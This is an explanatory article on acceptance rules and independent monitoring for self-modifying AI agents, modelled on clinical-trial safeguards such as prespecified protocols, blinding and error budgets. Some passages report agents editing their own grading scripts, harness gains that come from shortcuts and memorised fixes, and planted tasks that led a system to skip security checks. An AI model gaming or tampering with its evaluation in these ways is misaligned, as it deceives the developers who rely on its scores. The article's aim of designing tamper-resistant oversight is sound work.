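# Prespecified acceptance rules and independent monitoring for AI systems that modify themselves

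## Self-modifying AI systems and monitored clinical trials

A self-modifying AI system proposes changes to its own prompts, tools, code or weights and keeps the changes that are accepted. Prompts are the standing instructions given to a language model, and tools are programs it can call, such as a file editor. The code around the model controls what input the model receives and when it stops. The weights are the numbers the model learns during training. Many of these systems are coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit programs to complete a software task. Coding suits self-modification because the agent is largely software and tests can quickly check whether a program works.

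*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses "self-evolving" to mean much the same thing. Under its definition, an agent must start some of its exploration itself, and its updates must come from its own experience and have a lasting effect on its behaviour. The survey describes full autonomy as still an aspiration.

When an AI system modifies itself, some person or rule has to decide which changes to keep. Clinical researchers have faced a similar decision for decades. Results on a new treatment arrive patient by patient, chance can make a useless treatment look good for a while, and the company that hopes to sell the treatment often pays for the study. Researchers have developed safeguards against these problems, including rules fixed in advance and independent committees that alone see the early results. How well those safeguards would work for AI depends on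 how closely the two situations match.

### One round of self-modification

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent proposes one change to itself each day for 100 days. The proposer is the part of the system that generates changes. The incumbent is the version now in use, the candidate is the changed version that may replace it, and the gate is the rule or body that accepts or rejects the candidate.

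*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of self-improvement into four stages and illustrates them with an agent that keeps submitting untested patches (proposed edits to a program). In the diagnosis stage, the system finds this habit in its records. It then proposes adding an instruction to its own prompt that requires tests before submission. Next, it evaluates the change on coding tasks not used in the diagnosis. If the change passes the gate, the instruction stays in the prompt and affects all later work. A reminder that applied only to the current patch would not count as self-improvement, because nothing would persist.

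The next round starts from whichever version was kept. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) write this as a rule, with Aₜ as the agent in round t. Aₜ₊₁ is the candidate if the gate accepts it, and Aₜ otherwise.

Self-modifying AI systems usually accept any candidate version that scores higher than the current one on the available tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this greedy rule near-universal. Some systems use stricter rules. Self-Harness, one of the systems compared in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), requires a gain on the tasks used for development and no loss on a separate set.

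A single score does not show how many tasks the candidate gained and lost relative to the incumbent. Suppose the two versions get different results on 20% of tasks. A test of 200 tasks would then have about 40 discordant pairs, which are tasks where exactly one version succeeds. The other 160 tasks do not help determine which version is better. If the candidate wins 22 of the discordant pairs and loses 18, its score rises by two percentage points, but it fails 18 tasks that the incumbent could do. Zhou and colleagues therefore want both rates reported, here 11% gained and 9% lost.

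Changes that fix one failure sometimes break other behaviour. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a gate that re-runs earlier cases before it allows an agent's change to persist. Of 383 changes that the gate rejected, 211 had improved the failure that prompted them but damaged behaviour the gate was meant to protect. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211. Each round checked at most two protected cases, so the gate may well have missed further damage.

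### Systems that change themselves

Prompts are the easiest part of an AI system to change. In ZayxShawn's experiments, a second model suggested one edit per round to the prompt of a small agent that answered school arithmetic and science questions. Commercial coding agents already modify themselves in milder ways. Claude Code writes notes for its own later use, which the user can inspect and edit. Gemini CLI drafts memories and skills but waits for the user's approval.

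Live-SWE-agent writes and revises its own tools while it works on a software problem. Other systems rewrite their own code. Gödel Agent does so while it is running, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure that covers whole family lines of agents. The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases some edits on a comparison with an agent from another family line that attempted the same task. Hyperagents can also modify the procedure it uses to improve itself.

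The deepest change a self-modifying system can make is to its own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a model writes its own training data and update instructions, then is trained on them, which makes lasting changes to its weights. This remains a research method. None of the coding products that Zhou and colleagues catalogued in September 2026 had public documentation of weight updates based on a user's own projects.

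The closest real counterpart to the invented agent is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025). It ran for 80 iterations over about two weeks, producing one new agent in each. Its success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. Each new agent first attempted 10 tasks. Those that could still edit code attempted 60 in total, and only the strongest attempted 200. However, the system keeps an archive of all versions that still function, and any of them can become the parent of the next, so there is no single incumbent.

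### How a confirmatory trial works

A confirmatory trial is a late-stage study meant to establish whether a treatment works, usually so that a regulator can decide whether to approve it. The sponsor, often a drug company, is responsible for the trial and typically pays for it. In a hypothetical trial, 400 patients in the treatment arm receive a new drug and 400 in the control arm receive the standard drug, on which half recover. Under the protocol, the trial's written plan, the new drug counts as effective if at least 28 more patients recover on it than on the standard drug.

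The null hypothesis is the possibility that the trial is designed to rule out. In this trial, it is that the new drug is no better, so half of its patients would recover too. Even if that is true, luck will sometimes produce a lead of 28. Concluding that a treatment works when it does not is a type I error, and its probability under this protocol is about 2.5%.

Power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. If the new drug raises recovery from 50% to 60%, this trial has a power of about 81%. With half as many patients, and the required lead reset to 20 to hold the type I error near 2.5%, power falls to about 52%, so the smaller trial would miss the improvement almost half the time.

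Blinding means that patients and doctors do not know who receives which drug. A doctor who knew, and hoped the new drug worked, might record a borderline case as a recovery.

An interim look is an inspection of results before the planned end of data collection. Suppose someone checks the invented trial halfway, accepts the drug if it leads by 20, and otherwise checks again at the end for a lead of 28. A useless drug now has two opportunities to be accepted by chance, and the type I error rises from 2.5% to about 4%. Trials with planned interim looks use stricter thresholds to compensate. Interim looks are still useful. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how the Women's Health Initiative trial of oestrogen plus progestin stopped early after planned safety monitoring showed higher risks of breast cancer and cardiovascular disease.

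FDA's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) defines an adaptive design as one that lets interim results change the trial in ways the protocol specified before the trial began. For example, a trial might start with two doses and continue with the one that looks better at the interim analysis.

Someone has to read the interim results, but a sponsor that did so would know how its drug was doing while the sponsor could still influence the trial. The task therefore often goes to a data monitoring committee (DMC), an independent group that sees the results for each arm (the unblinded results) and advises whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Suppose 15 patients in the invented trial have had a stroke by the halfway point. The sponsor and the doctors know only the total, but the committee sees that 12 of the 15 were taking the new drug and can advise the sponsor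 to stop.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Most of this vocabulary has a counterpart in self-modification.

| Clinical trial | Self-modifying system |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Developer |
| Control arm | Incumbent |
| Treatment arm | Candidate |
| Patient | Test task |
| Protocol | Acceptance rule written before the run |
| Interim data | Test scores so far |
| Null hypothesis | The candidate is no better than the incumbent |
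| Type I error | False acceptance: accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, or is worse by more than a stated margin where the rule has one |
| Power | Probability that the gate accepts a real improvement |
| Blinding | Hidden pool: test tasks that neither the proposer nor its developers can see |
| Data monitoring committee | Independent reviewers who see the scores, where a run has any |

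The developer has an advantage over the sponsor of the invented trial, because it can run both versions of an agent on every task, while each patient takes only one of the two drugs. Neither version can then score better just because it was given easier tasks.

Blinding is harder to apply to self-modifying AI systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the parent agent analyses its own benchmark logs and bases its next proposal on them, much as if a drug developer designed the next drug while reading unblinded trial results as they came in. The proposer needs some failures to work from, but a task that helped shape a change is no longer a neutral test of that change.

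A more serious difference is that a clinical trial tests one fixed treatment, or at most a few named in the protocol, while in a self-modifying system each accepted change becomes part of the next comparator. The invented agent's candidate on day 1 is compared with the original version. By day 60, the candidate may be compared with a version containing ten accepted changes, which nobody has compared directly with the original. A false acceptance then does more harm than the one bad change, because later versions build on it. Zhang and colleagues tried a variant of their system that kept only the latest working version, and found that a poor modification made later improvements harder to achieve. It is also not enough for every change to pass its own test. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, performance declined as individually validated rules accumulated.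 If the system can revise its own improvement procedure, as Hyperagents can, an accepted change may also affect how it generates and checks the next ones, whereas a drug does not affect how the next trial is run.

A self-modifying AI system can also go through far more tests than a medical treatment, which regulators usually judge on a handful of confirmatory trials. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that an agent the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left running for two days carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. That agent was tuning a smaller model, not itself, but a self-modifying system could test candidates just as quickly. A 2.5% chance of accepting something useless is tolerable in a single trial, but across 100 useless candidates it lets through two or three on average. Each clinical trial also recruits new patients, while an agent tends to be tested on the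 same tasks repeatedly because, as ZayxShawn points out, it rarely has a supply of new ones with known answers.

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI system can sometimes tamper with its own test. A coding agent with write access to the wrong folder can change the script that grades it. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of real self-improvement runs that found this kind of tampering in several systems. In some cases, the edits survived in the ancestry of the agent that the run selected as its best. This can happen without malice, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep a change that raises the score by weakening the grader. Shah and Kathrotia advise developers to keep grading scripts and logs in read-only storage that the agent cannot alter.

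The last difference is that software changes are easier to reverse than a course of treatment, since a developer can often restore yesterday's version of an agent within minutes. A false acceptance can therefore do far less harm than a type I error in medicine. This supports a gate less strict than a drug regulator's, at least for small changes that are easy to isolate. The argument is weaker for changes to a model's weights, because restoring an earlier copy also discards every other change made since, and it weakens further with time. Zhou and colleagues describe a study of agents that accumulated skills, or stored procedures. Removing the harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because later skills had already inherited their errors. Pu and colleagues report a similar case with Hyperagents, in which experimenters planted tasks that led the system to add a standing instruction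 to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

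## Why useless and harmful changes get accepted

A gate judges changes only by test scores, and a score can rise for reasons other than a better agent. The invented coding agent, with its 100 daily changes, illustrates how large each effect can be. All its figures are hypothetical.

### Chance under the greedy rule

Suppose the gate tests the candidate and the incumbent on the same 100 new tasks, and 20 of these turn out to be discordant pairs, meaning that only one of the two succeeds. If the change makes no difference to the agent's ability, each discordant pair is equally likely to favor either version. The probability of a 10–10 tie is 0.176, so each version has a 0.412 probability of scoring higher. The greedy rule accepts any candidate that scores higher, so it would accept about 41% of useless changes.

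Those changes would look worthwhile in the log. A useless candidate that passes shows an average gain of 4.3 points, because the gate rejects candidates with unlucky scores. Over the whole run, the reported gains would add up to about 176 points on a scale with a maximum of 100, but the agent would be no better than on day 1.

The greedy rule accepts harmful changes less often than useless ones. A candidate that tends to lose 60% of its discordant pairs lowers the agent's true score by four points, and the rule still accepts it about 13% of the time. With 1,000 tasks and 200 discordant pairs, that rate falls below 0.2%. The larger test accepts useless changes more often, about 47% of the time, because ties are rarer, but their average false gain shrinks to 1.2 points.

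The gate could require more than a higher score. If it required 15 wins out of 20, it would accept only 2% of useless changes, but also only 13% of changes that really add four points. With a test this small, a rule that prevents most false acceptances also misses many real improvements.

Some of this noise comes from the agent itself, since a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened part of SWE-bench. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise.

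### Picking the best of several candidates

Many systems generate several candidates and keep the one that scores highest. For example, *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system that stores a pool of harnesses and exports the best one at the end. A harness is everything around a fixed model that shapes its work, such as prompts, tools and control code.

With 20 discordant pairs, the score difference between a useless candidate and the incumbent has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 20 useless candidates therefore appears to gain about 8 points on average, an effect called selection bias or the winner's curse.

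Real candidates' measured gains are not fully independent, because all candidates are compared with the same incumbent and any random error in its score affects every comparison. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) separated this shared noise from the noise specific to each candidate and found that the candidate-specific noise made up 44% to 60% of the variance. At those proportions, the best of 20 useless candidates would appear to gain about 6 points.

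Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, with four rewrites per round, and scored the results on 600 tasks that weren't used for selection. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the current version. In a preregistered study, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection tasks than on the other tasks when selection used 16 tasks, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256.

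A candidate with an inflated score can still be the right choice. If a developer must pick one of 20 similar candidates, the highest scorer is the best guess, but it is a mistake to believe the 8 points. The stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did not beat the greedy rule over whole runs, so better statistics on each decision may not produce a better final agent.

Scoring the starting version and the current one on 64 tasks never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

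### Checking results before the test is over

A gate can save computing time by stopping a test as soon as the candidate looks better. Under the greedy rule, stopping early doubles the rate of false acceptance. Over 20 discordant pairs, a useless candidate has an 82% chance of being ahead at some point, compared with a 41% chance of being ahead at the end.

A significance test accepts a candidate only if a useless one would rarely do so well. This slows the problem but doesn't remove it, because the test's nominal error rate assumes that someone looks at the data only once. *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates that when researchers repeat the same test as data come in, a nominal 5% error rate grows to about 14% after five looks and 19% after ten. It reaches 25% after 20 looks and 37% after 100 (Pocock, *Size of cancer clinical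 trials and stopping rules*, 1978), and with unlimited looks a false finding is certain.

These figures count errors in both directions. A gate that accepts only apparent improvements would make half as many errors, so its error rate would rise from 2.5% after one look to about 7% after five and nearly 10% after ten.

Armitage and colleagues also covered yes-or-no results, which behave like the wins and losses in discordant pairs. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced their table for such results by simulation, testing after every result. With a nominal error rate of 5%, the actual rate reached about 10% within 20 results and 23% within 100.

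Pocock's remedy is a stricter threshold at every analysis. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%, the threshold must be 1.58% if there will be five analyses and 1.06% if there will be ten, and researchers must choose the number of analyses in advance. He applied this to a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses. At the last one, 34% of patients had responded to one drug combination and 53% to the other. That difference would have passed a single test at 5%, but it missed the 1.58% threshold, and Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive. In his survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had analysed results early, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none.

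*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that repeatedly peeking at the data raises power as well as the error rate, so the error rate alone does not determine how many reported findings are false.

### Running a hundred tests

Suppose all 100 of the agent's changes are useless and the gate tests each one separately at the 5% significance level. On average the gate will accept five of them, and the probability that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

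False acceptances can make up a large share of accepted changes even when some changes are good. If ten of the 100 changes are real improvements and the gate has a power of 50%, it accepts on average five of them and 4.5 of the 90 useless ones, so almost half of the changes it accepts are useless.

The developer could limit the error budget, the total probability of false acceptance over the run, to 5% by testing each change at 0.05%. A candidate would then have to win 18 of its 20 discordant pairs, a gain of 16 points, and few single changes are that good. Using larger tests or dividing the error budget less evenly can reduce the gain a change needs.

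### Reusing the same tasks

In a self-modifying system, luck in one test influences which candidates come next, because each candidate builds on earlier acceptances. Dividing the error by 100 assumes there is no such influence. If the gate uses the same 100 tasks throughout, results on those tasks have already helped shape the candidate on day 40.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) covers this problem as adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results on a dataset influence what an analyst tries next on the same data. A score on held-out data, which is kept back for checking, is a fair estimate only while whatever is being tested is independent of that data.

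Their simulation shows how quickly a checking set can stop being independent of the classifier it is used to check. They generated 10,000 examples for building a classifier and 10,000 for checking it. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst kept measurements that happened to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on the checking set because the analyst had used that set to choose the measurements, and their small chance correlations with the label added up.

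An agent can accumulate changes that improve its score by chance in the same way. A line added to its prompt may happen to help with three of the 100 tasks, so the acceptance rule keeps it, and the next change adds a line that helps with two more. This can happen even if the proposer never sees the tasks, because each acceptance or rejection reveals something about them.

Reusing the same tasks can also block good changes. If 8 points of the incumbent's score come from luck on those tasks, a candidate that is really 4 points better but does not share that luck will score 4 points lower. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it but do not isolate it as the cause.

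Reusing a set of tasks inflates scores more when the set is small. After 11 to 20 rounds in Hu and Tang's experiments, the incumbent's score was inflated by 13.6 points on a reused set of 16 tasks, 7.2 points on 64 and 1.7 points on 256.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found little overfitting with larger validation sets. They had a Claude-based agent develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, most with 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples. They then gave another agent the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (roughly, short pieces of words). The second agent largely matched the first agent's performance, even though such a short description could not convey many quirks of the validation set. The first agent did just as well when it was told only whether each model beat the previous best as when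 it was given the scores.

The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on data they had never seen.

Bertran and colleagues also use a worst-case guarantee for agents that learn only whether each attempt improved on the best so far. With high probability, a score on n tasks differs from the true success rate by at most

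√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n),

where N is the number of possible histories of acceptances and rejections and δ is the permitted probability of error. Ten acceptances in 100 tests allow about 17 trillion histories. With δ at 5%, the margin is about 6 points for 5,000 tasks and 41 points for 100. Actual inflation is usually much smaller, but a gate that reuses 100 tasks for 100 days gets almost no protection from this guarantee.

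### Changes that memorise fixes

Some changes raise the score by storing answers to failures the proposer has already seen. Suppose a candidate's prompt contains the solutions to five tasks that the incumbent failed. The candidate solves all five and fails none that the incumbent solved. A useless change would do that only 3% of the time, so the candidate passes a test at the 5% significance level. The gain on those tasks is real and would appear again if the test were repeated, but the stored answers do not help with other work.

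Recent evidence suggests such changes are common. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined harnesses that AI systems had improved automatically. They disabled every shortcut they could find in each new harness and measured how far the score fell. They also gave the original harness as much computing power as the new one used, to measure how much of the gain came from extra attempts. Across 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted on average for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%.

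One benchmark in the study has multiple-choice questions in advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used for improvement, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and the option that said this was always the right answer. All three improvement systems found this pattern. When Claude Opus 4.8 revised its own harness, its score rose by 48.6 points, and the analysis attributed the whole gain to overfitting.

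Testing on new questions from the same benchmark did not reveal the trick, because those questions had the same flaw. One small model with an improved harness correctly answered all 53 new questions with the special option, but only 22 of the 71 without it.

Checking the code for shortcuts does not catch every harmful change. In two coding settings, Ding and colleagues found no shortcut and no effect of extra computing, yet the new harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Choosing the harness by its score on a separate validation set helped in 10 of 16 settings and hurt in 6.

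Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, divided the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench into 45 for improving the harness, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the success rate on the final 34 was 63.2% both before and after the harness was changed. When they let a system adapt its harness to one task at a time, they found that "most edits memorize fixes rather than distilling strategies". One edit named the exact version of a program to install, and another put facts about a particular dataset into the prompt.

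Storing such details can be useful if the agent will keep doing the same task. In the same study, adapting the harness to individual video-game-like puzzles raised scores by about 80% compared with repeated attempts using a fixed harness. The problem arises when a gate uses success on familiar tasks as evidence about unfamiliar ones. For example, *Harness-R1* (2026) keeps changes that help when the agent repeats its tasks, and acknowledges that this ties the reward to the tasks that supplied the failures. The separate task set in *Self-Harness* (2026) offers some protection against memorised fixes, but using the same held-out set for every acceptance decision gradually selects for changes that suit that set.

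### Attempts that nobody counts

Every correction for multiple tests depends on knowing how many tests were run. Suppose an agent privately tests up to 14 useless variants of a change, each on new tasks with a 5% false-positive rate, and submits the first that passes. The log contains only one successful test with a 5% false-positive rate, but the chance that at least one variant would pass was 51%.

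Restarts have the same effect on a larger scale. A developer might limit the probability of a false acceptance to 5% per run, then start a new run with a new 5% allowance whenever no change is accepted. After ten runs of useless changes, the probability of at least one false acceptance is 40%. Readers can't see this if the final report describes only the tenth run.

*A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* describes researchers who add participants after a disappointing result and test again, often believing in good faith that they are only increasing the study's power. A developer does the same thing by adding 50 tasks to an evaluation after a change narrowly fails it, then testing the change again.

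The guarantee that Bertran and colleagues use also fails in this situation, because it requires a limit on the number of attempts to be set before the first attempt. An automatic count of attempts that survives restarts is therefore part of the test, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

| Cause | Sign in the logs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under the greedy rule | Many small gains that add up to far more than the current version's lead over the original | Require a clear margin or a statistical test, with enough tasks to detect real gains |
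| Best of several candidates | The winner's score drops on new tasks | Retest the winner on tasks that played no part in choosing it |
| Repeated looks | Tests stop at different lengths, often just after the candidate takes the lead | Fix the number of looks and a stricter threshold in advance, or use an anytime-valid test, whose error limit holds however often someone looks |
| Many tests | About as many acceptances as chance alone would produce | Divide one error budget among all tests in the run |
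| Reuse of one validation set | A growing gap between scores on the reused tasks and on new ones | Use more tasks, replace them regularly and reveal only acceptance or rejection |
| Memorised fixes | Changes that contain specific answers, file names or program versions | Test on different kinds of tasks, and again with suspected shortcuts disabled |
| Uncounted attempts and restarts | Missing run numbers, or more computing use than the listed tests explain | Record every attempt automatically and carry the count across restarts |

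## What to fix before the first change is tested

If developers choose the score, the number of tasks or how to treat crashed runs after seeing the results, they can pick whatever favours the change, even without meaning to. Recording these choices in a protocol before the first test prevents this. A protocol for the coding agent might look like this, with invented figures.

| Item | Choice for the coding agent | Main alternative |
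|---|---|---|
| Object accepted | A frozen package of model, prompts, tools, control code and settings | A training procedure, if the agent will retrain itself |
| Permitted changes | Prompts, tools and control code, but never the tests, task pool, log or protocol | Prompts only |
| Task distribution | Random draws from a hidden pool of 20,000 past tasks | New tasks for every test |
| Score | Share of tasks on which every hidden check passes within 30 minutes | Partial credit |
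| Comparator | The incumbent, with the same tasks and limits, plus the original version on days 50 and 100 | The original version every time |
| Smallest gain that matters | 4 points | A smaller gain, with far more tasks |
| Safety measures | Reject if the candidate deletes outside files, exposes passwords or disables tests on more tasks than the incumbent | Allow a small stated margin |
| Sample size | 2,200 tasks, or 3,200 if over 25% of the first 700 are discordant pairs | A fixed number |
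| Looks and stopping | Stop after 700 tasks if the candidate is behind, and accept only at the end | An anytime-valid test |
| Error budget | 5% for the run, or 0.05% per change | Unequal shares |
| Failed runs | A crash or timeout counts as a failure; after an outage, both versions repeat the task | Count every interruption as a failure |
| Who decides | A program applies the rule, and a named reviewer can veto an acceptance | A committee |

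### Accepting a version or a procedure

The acceptance rule applies to the whole package, including the model and the prompt, because a prompt that helps one model may not help another. If the developer tests a prompt with one model and installs it with a newer model, the test result does not apply to the version in use.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which a system keeps a change only when a statistical test supports it. The framework treats accepting a trained version and accepting the procedure that produced it as separate decisions. For example, a system might train a copy of itself with a lower learning rate, so that each training step changes the weights less, and the copy might be more accurate. The system could then install that copy or use the lower rate in all future training.

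The two decisions need different evidence. To justify installing the copy, the developer compares it with the incumbent on newly sampled tasks. To justify the lower rate, the developer must train several times at each rate, with fresh randomness each time, and compare the resulting scores. Each pair of training runs counts as one observation, however many tasks go into its scores.

For example, a new training procedure might add four points on average, with a standard deviation of five points between runs. About 21% of training runs would then make the agent worse. A test of the procedure with a 0.05% error allowance would need just over 30 pairs of runs to have 80% power. Even after the procedure passed, each version it produced would need its own test, because about one in five would be worse.

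### Tasks, score and comparator

The mix of tasks can determine whether a change counts as an improvement. Suppose a candidate gains ten points on Python tasks and loses six on Java tasks. Its overall score rises by 6.8 points if 80% of the tasks are in Python and the rest are in Java, but falls by 1.2 if only 30% are in Python. The protocol should therefore use the mix of work the agent will do, and fix it before anyone knows which tasks the candidate does well on.

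Using new tasks for every test would give the best evidence about future work, but 100 tests of 2,200 tasks each would require 220,000 tasks. Wu and colleagues show that a developer can instead freeze the candidate and then draw tasks at random, with replacement, from a fixed pool. Each test is valid for that pool even if earlier tests used some of the same tasks. However, the results don't support claims about work outside the pool, and an agent that gradually adapts to the pool's quirks can keep passing without improving elsewhere.

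A pass-or-fail score is easy to interpret but discards information. Partial credit and time saved retain more, but adjusting such scores can reverse a result. Suppose a candidate saves one minute on each of 90 tasks and loses 30 minutes on each of ten others. It is 2.1 minutes slower per task on average, but it appears 0.4 minutes faster if the developer caps every difference at five minutes to limit the effect of outliers. Wu and colleagues make the general point that a test of a capped score does not establish a gain in the original score.

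Comparing the candidate with the incumbent shows whether to install the candidate today. Both versions need the same limits on time and computing, since extra attempts alone can raise a score. Additional comparisons with the original version on days 50 and 100 show whether the accepted gains have accumulated.

### How many tasks a test needs

The number of tasks depends mainly on the smallest gain that the developer wants to detect. For paired results, it is approximately

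n = (a√D + b√(D − g²))² / g²,

where D is the share of discordant pairs, g is the true gain, and a and b are values of the normal distribution that correspond to the error allowance and the power. With D at 0.2, g at 0.04, an allowance of 0.05% (a = 3.29) and 80% power (b = 0.84), the answer is about 2,130 tasks. The protocol rounds this up to 2,200, which gives a power of about 82%. A gain of ten points would need only about 340 tasks, and a gain of two points about 8,500.

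The gain a candidate needs to pass is separate from the smallest gain that matters, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. If 440 of the 2,200 tasks are discordant pairs, a candidate passes with 255 wins and 185 losses, a measured gain of 3.2 points. With 50,000 tasks, a gain of 0.7 points would be enough. A developer who thinks such a small gain does not justify a more complicated agent should also write a minimum measured gain into the protocol.

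Testing less often reduces the number of agent runs much more than relaxing the error budget does. Raising the budget from 5% to 20% for the whole run would reduce each test from about 2,130 tasks to 1,730. With both versions attempting every task, 100 tests of 2,200 tasks take 440,000 agent runs. If the developer instead tested a bundle of changes every ten days, each of the ten tests could have an error allowance of 0.5% and need about 1,460 tasks, for a total of about 29,000 runs. However, a harmful change could pass in a bundle with several good ones.

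### Safety, early stopping and failed runs

An agent's average score can rise while it becomes more dangerous, so the protocol lists specific dangerous actions to be counted separately. If the candidate never exposes a password in 2,200 tasks, the 95% upper limit on its rate of doing so is still about 0.14%, which is about 14 times a week for an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a week.

Rejecting a candidate for any increase in errors is also harsh when the errors are common. If both versions disable a test on an average of about ten tasks in 2,200, the candidate will have the higher count about 45% of the time by chance. Allowing an increase within a stated margin makes sense for errors that are easy to repair, but less so for an exposed password.

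To save computing, the protocol ends a test early if the candidate is behind after 700 tasks. This stops about 48% of useless changes but less than 1% of changes whose true improvement is four points. The final threshold is set as if every test runs to the end, so a developer who ignores the early stop and continues does not raise the chance of a false acceptance above the planned limit. Accepting a change early would require a stricter threshold and leave fewer tasks on which to notice safety problems.

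The rules for scoring failed runs can change the test result. Suppose the candidate times out on 132 of the 2,200 tasks, and the incumbent solves half of those. Leaving these tasks out would remove 66 of the candidate's losses, a difference of three percentage points. The protocol therefore counts a timeout as a failure. A network outage is not evidence about either version, so both repeat the task, but whoever classifies the interruption should not know which version was ahead.

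The reviewer can veto a change that passed but cannot approve one that failed, because only the latter could create a false acceptance. The reviewer can therefore act on a concern that the protocol does not cover without weakening the error limit.

### The order of steps

The protocol covers the whole run. For each change, Wu and colleagues then set out an order that the coding agent could follow:

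1. The agent proposes a change and, if the developer wishes, screens it on development tasks.
2. The gate freezes the candidate, incumbent, score, sampling rule and statistical test.
3. The gate opens a numbered attempt and permanently records its error allowance.
4. The gate draws the tasks, runs both versions and reveals results only as the stopping rule permits.
5. The gate installs the candidate if it passes and its files match the frozen ones. Otherwise the incumbent stays.
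6. The gate logs the outcome and the allowance used, even if the attempt failed or was interrupted, and the next change starts from the version actually in use.

Screening is optional because it rejects some good changes along with the useless ones. If only one of the two versions passes on 40 of 200 screening tasks, requiring the new version to pass more tasks than the old one rejects about 56% of useless changes and 13% of changes that raise the pass rate by four percentage points. The screening results cannot count towards the final test, because the agent selected the change for doing well on the screening tasks.

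If the agent can edit the candidate after seeing test results, it can add fixes for the specific tasks the candidate failed. The old results then don't apply to the edited version, and retesting on the same tasks would reward the memorised fixes. Drawing the tasks before freezing the candidate creates the same risk if any leak to the proposer.

The incumbent needs to be frozen before the test. If an update breaks one of its tools halfway through, the candidate may win only because the incumbent got worse. The scoring method also needs to be fixed in advance. Otherwise, each possible method gives the candidate another chance to pass, just as uncounted attempts do.

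Recording a test's error allowance after seeing its result does the most damage. Suppose the gate has a total error budget of 5% and deducts the p-value of each change it accepts. A useless change gets a p-value of 3%, meaning that a useless change would do at least that well 3% of the time. The gate accepts it and records 2% remaining. But it would have accepted any p-value up to 5%, and it deducts nothing for rejected changes. Testing 100 useless changes this way would almost certainly produce at least one false acceptance, although the log would never show more than 5% used.

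The log should include crashed tests, because an unrecorded crash acts as an uncounted restart and gives the same change a new allowance. This risk is greatest when tests tend to stop while the candidate is losing. Several candidates tested on the same day need separate attempts or a test designed for all of them together.

None of this works if the agent can rewrite the procedure that accepts or rejects its changes. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the test data, the statistical test and the budget records in a protected layer that candidate changes cannot alter. A developer who wants to change that layer cannot justify doing so with a test passed under the old rules. Their proof that the order limits false acceptances over a whole run assumes that the protected layer works as described.

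### What regulators ask of adaptive trials

Drug regulators expect similar planning for trials that change in response to interim results. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common standards for medicines regulators, endorsed its draft guideline E20 in June 2025. Under the version that FDA released, sponsors must specify the number and timing of interim analyses, the type of change allowed, the statistical methods, the expected rule for making the change and the measures that protect the trial's integrity before the trial starts. They must also justify adapting the trial at all, and should generally keep adaptations few and simple.

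Sponsors have to limit the probability of a type I error to a level set in advance. E20 warns that changing the sample size in response to the apparent treatment effect can more than double that probability if the analysis ignores the change.

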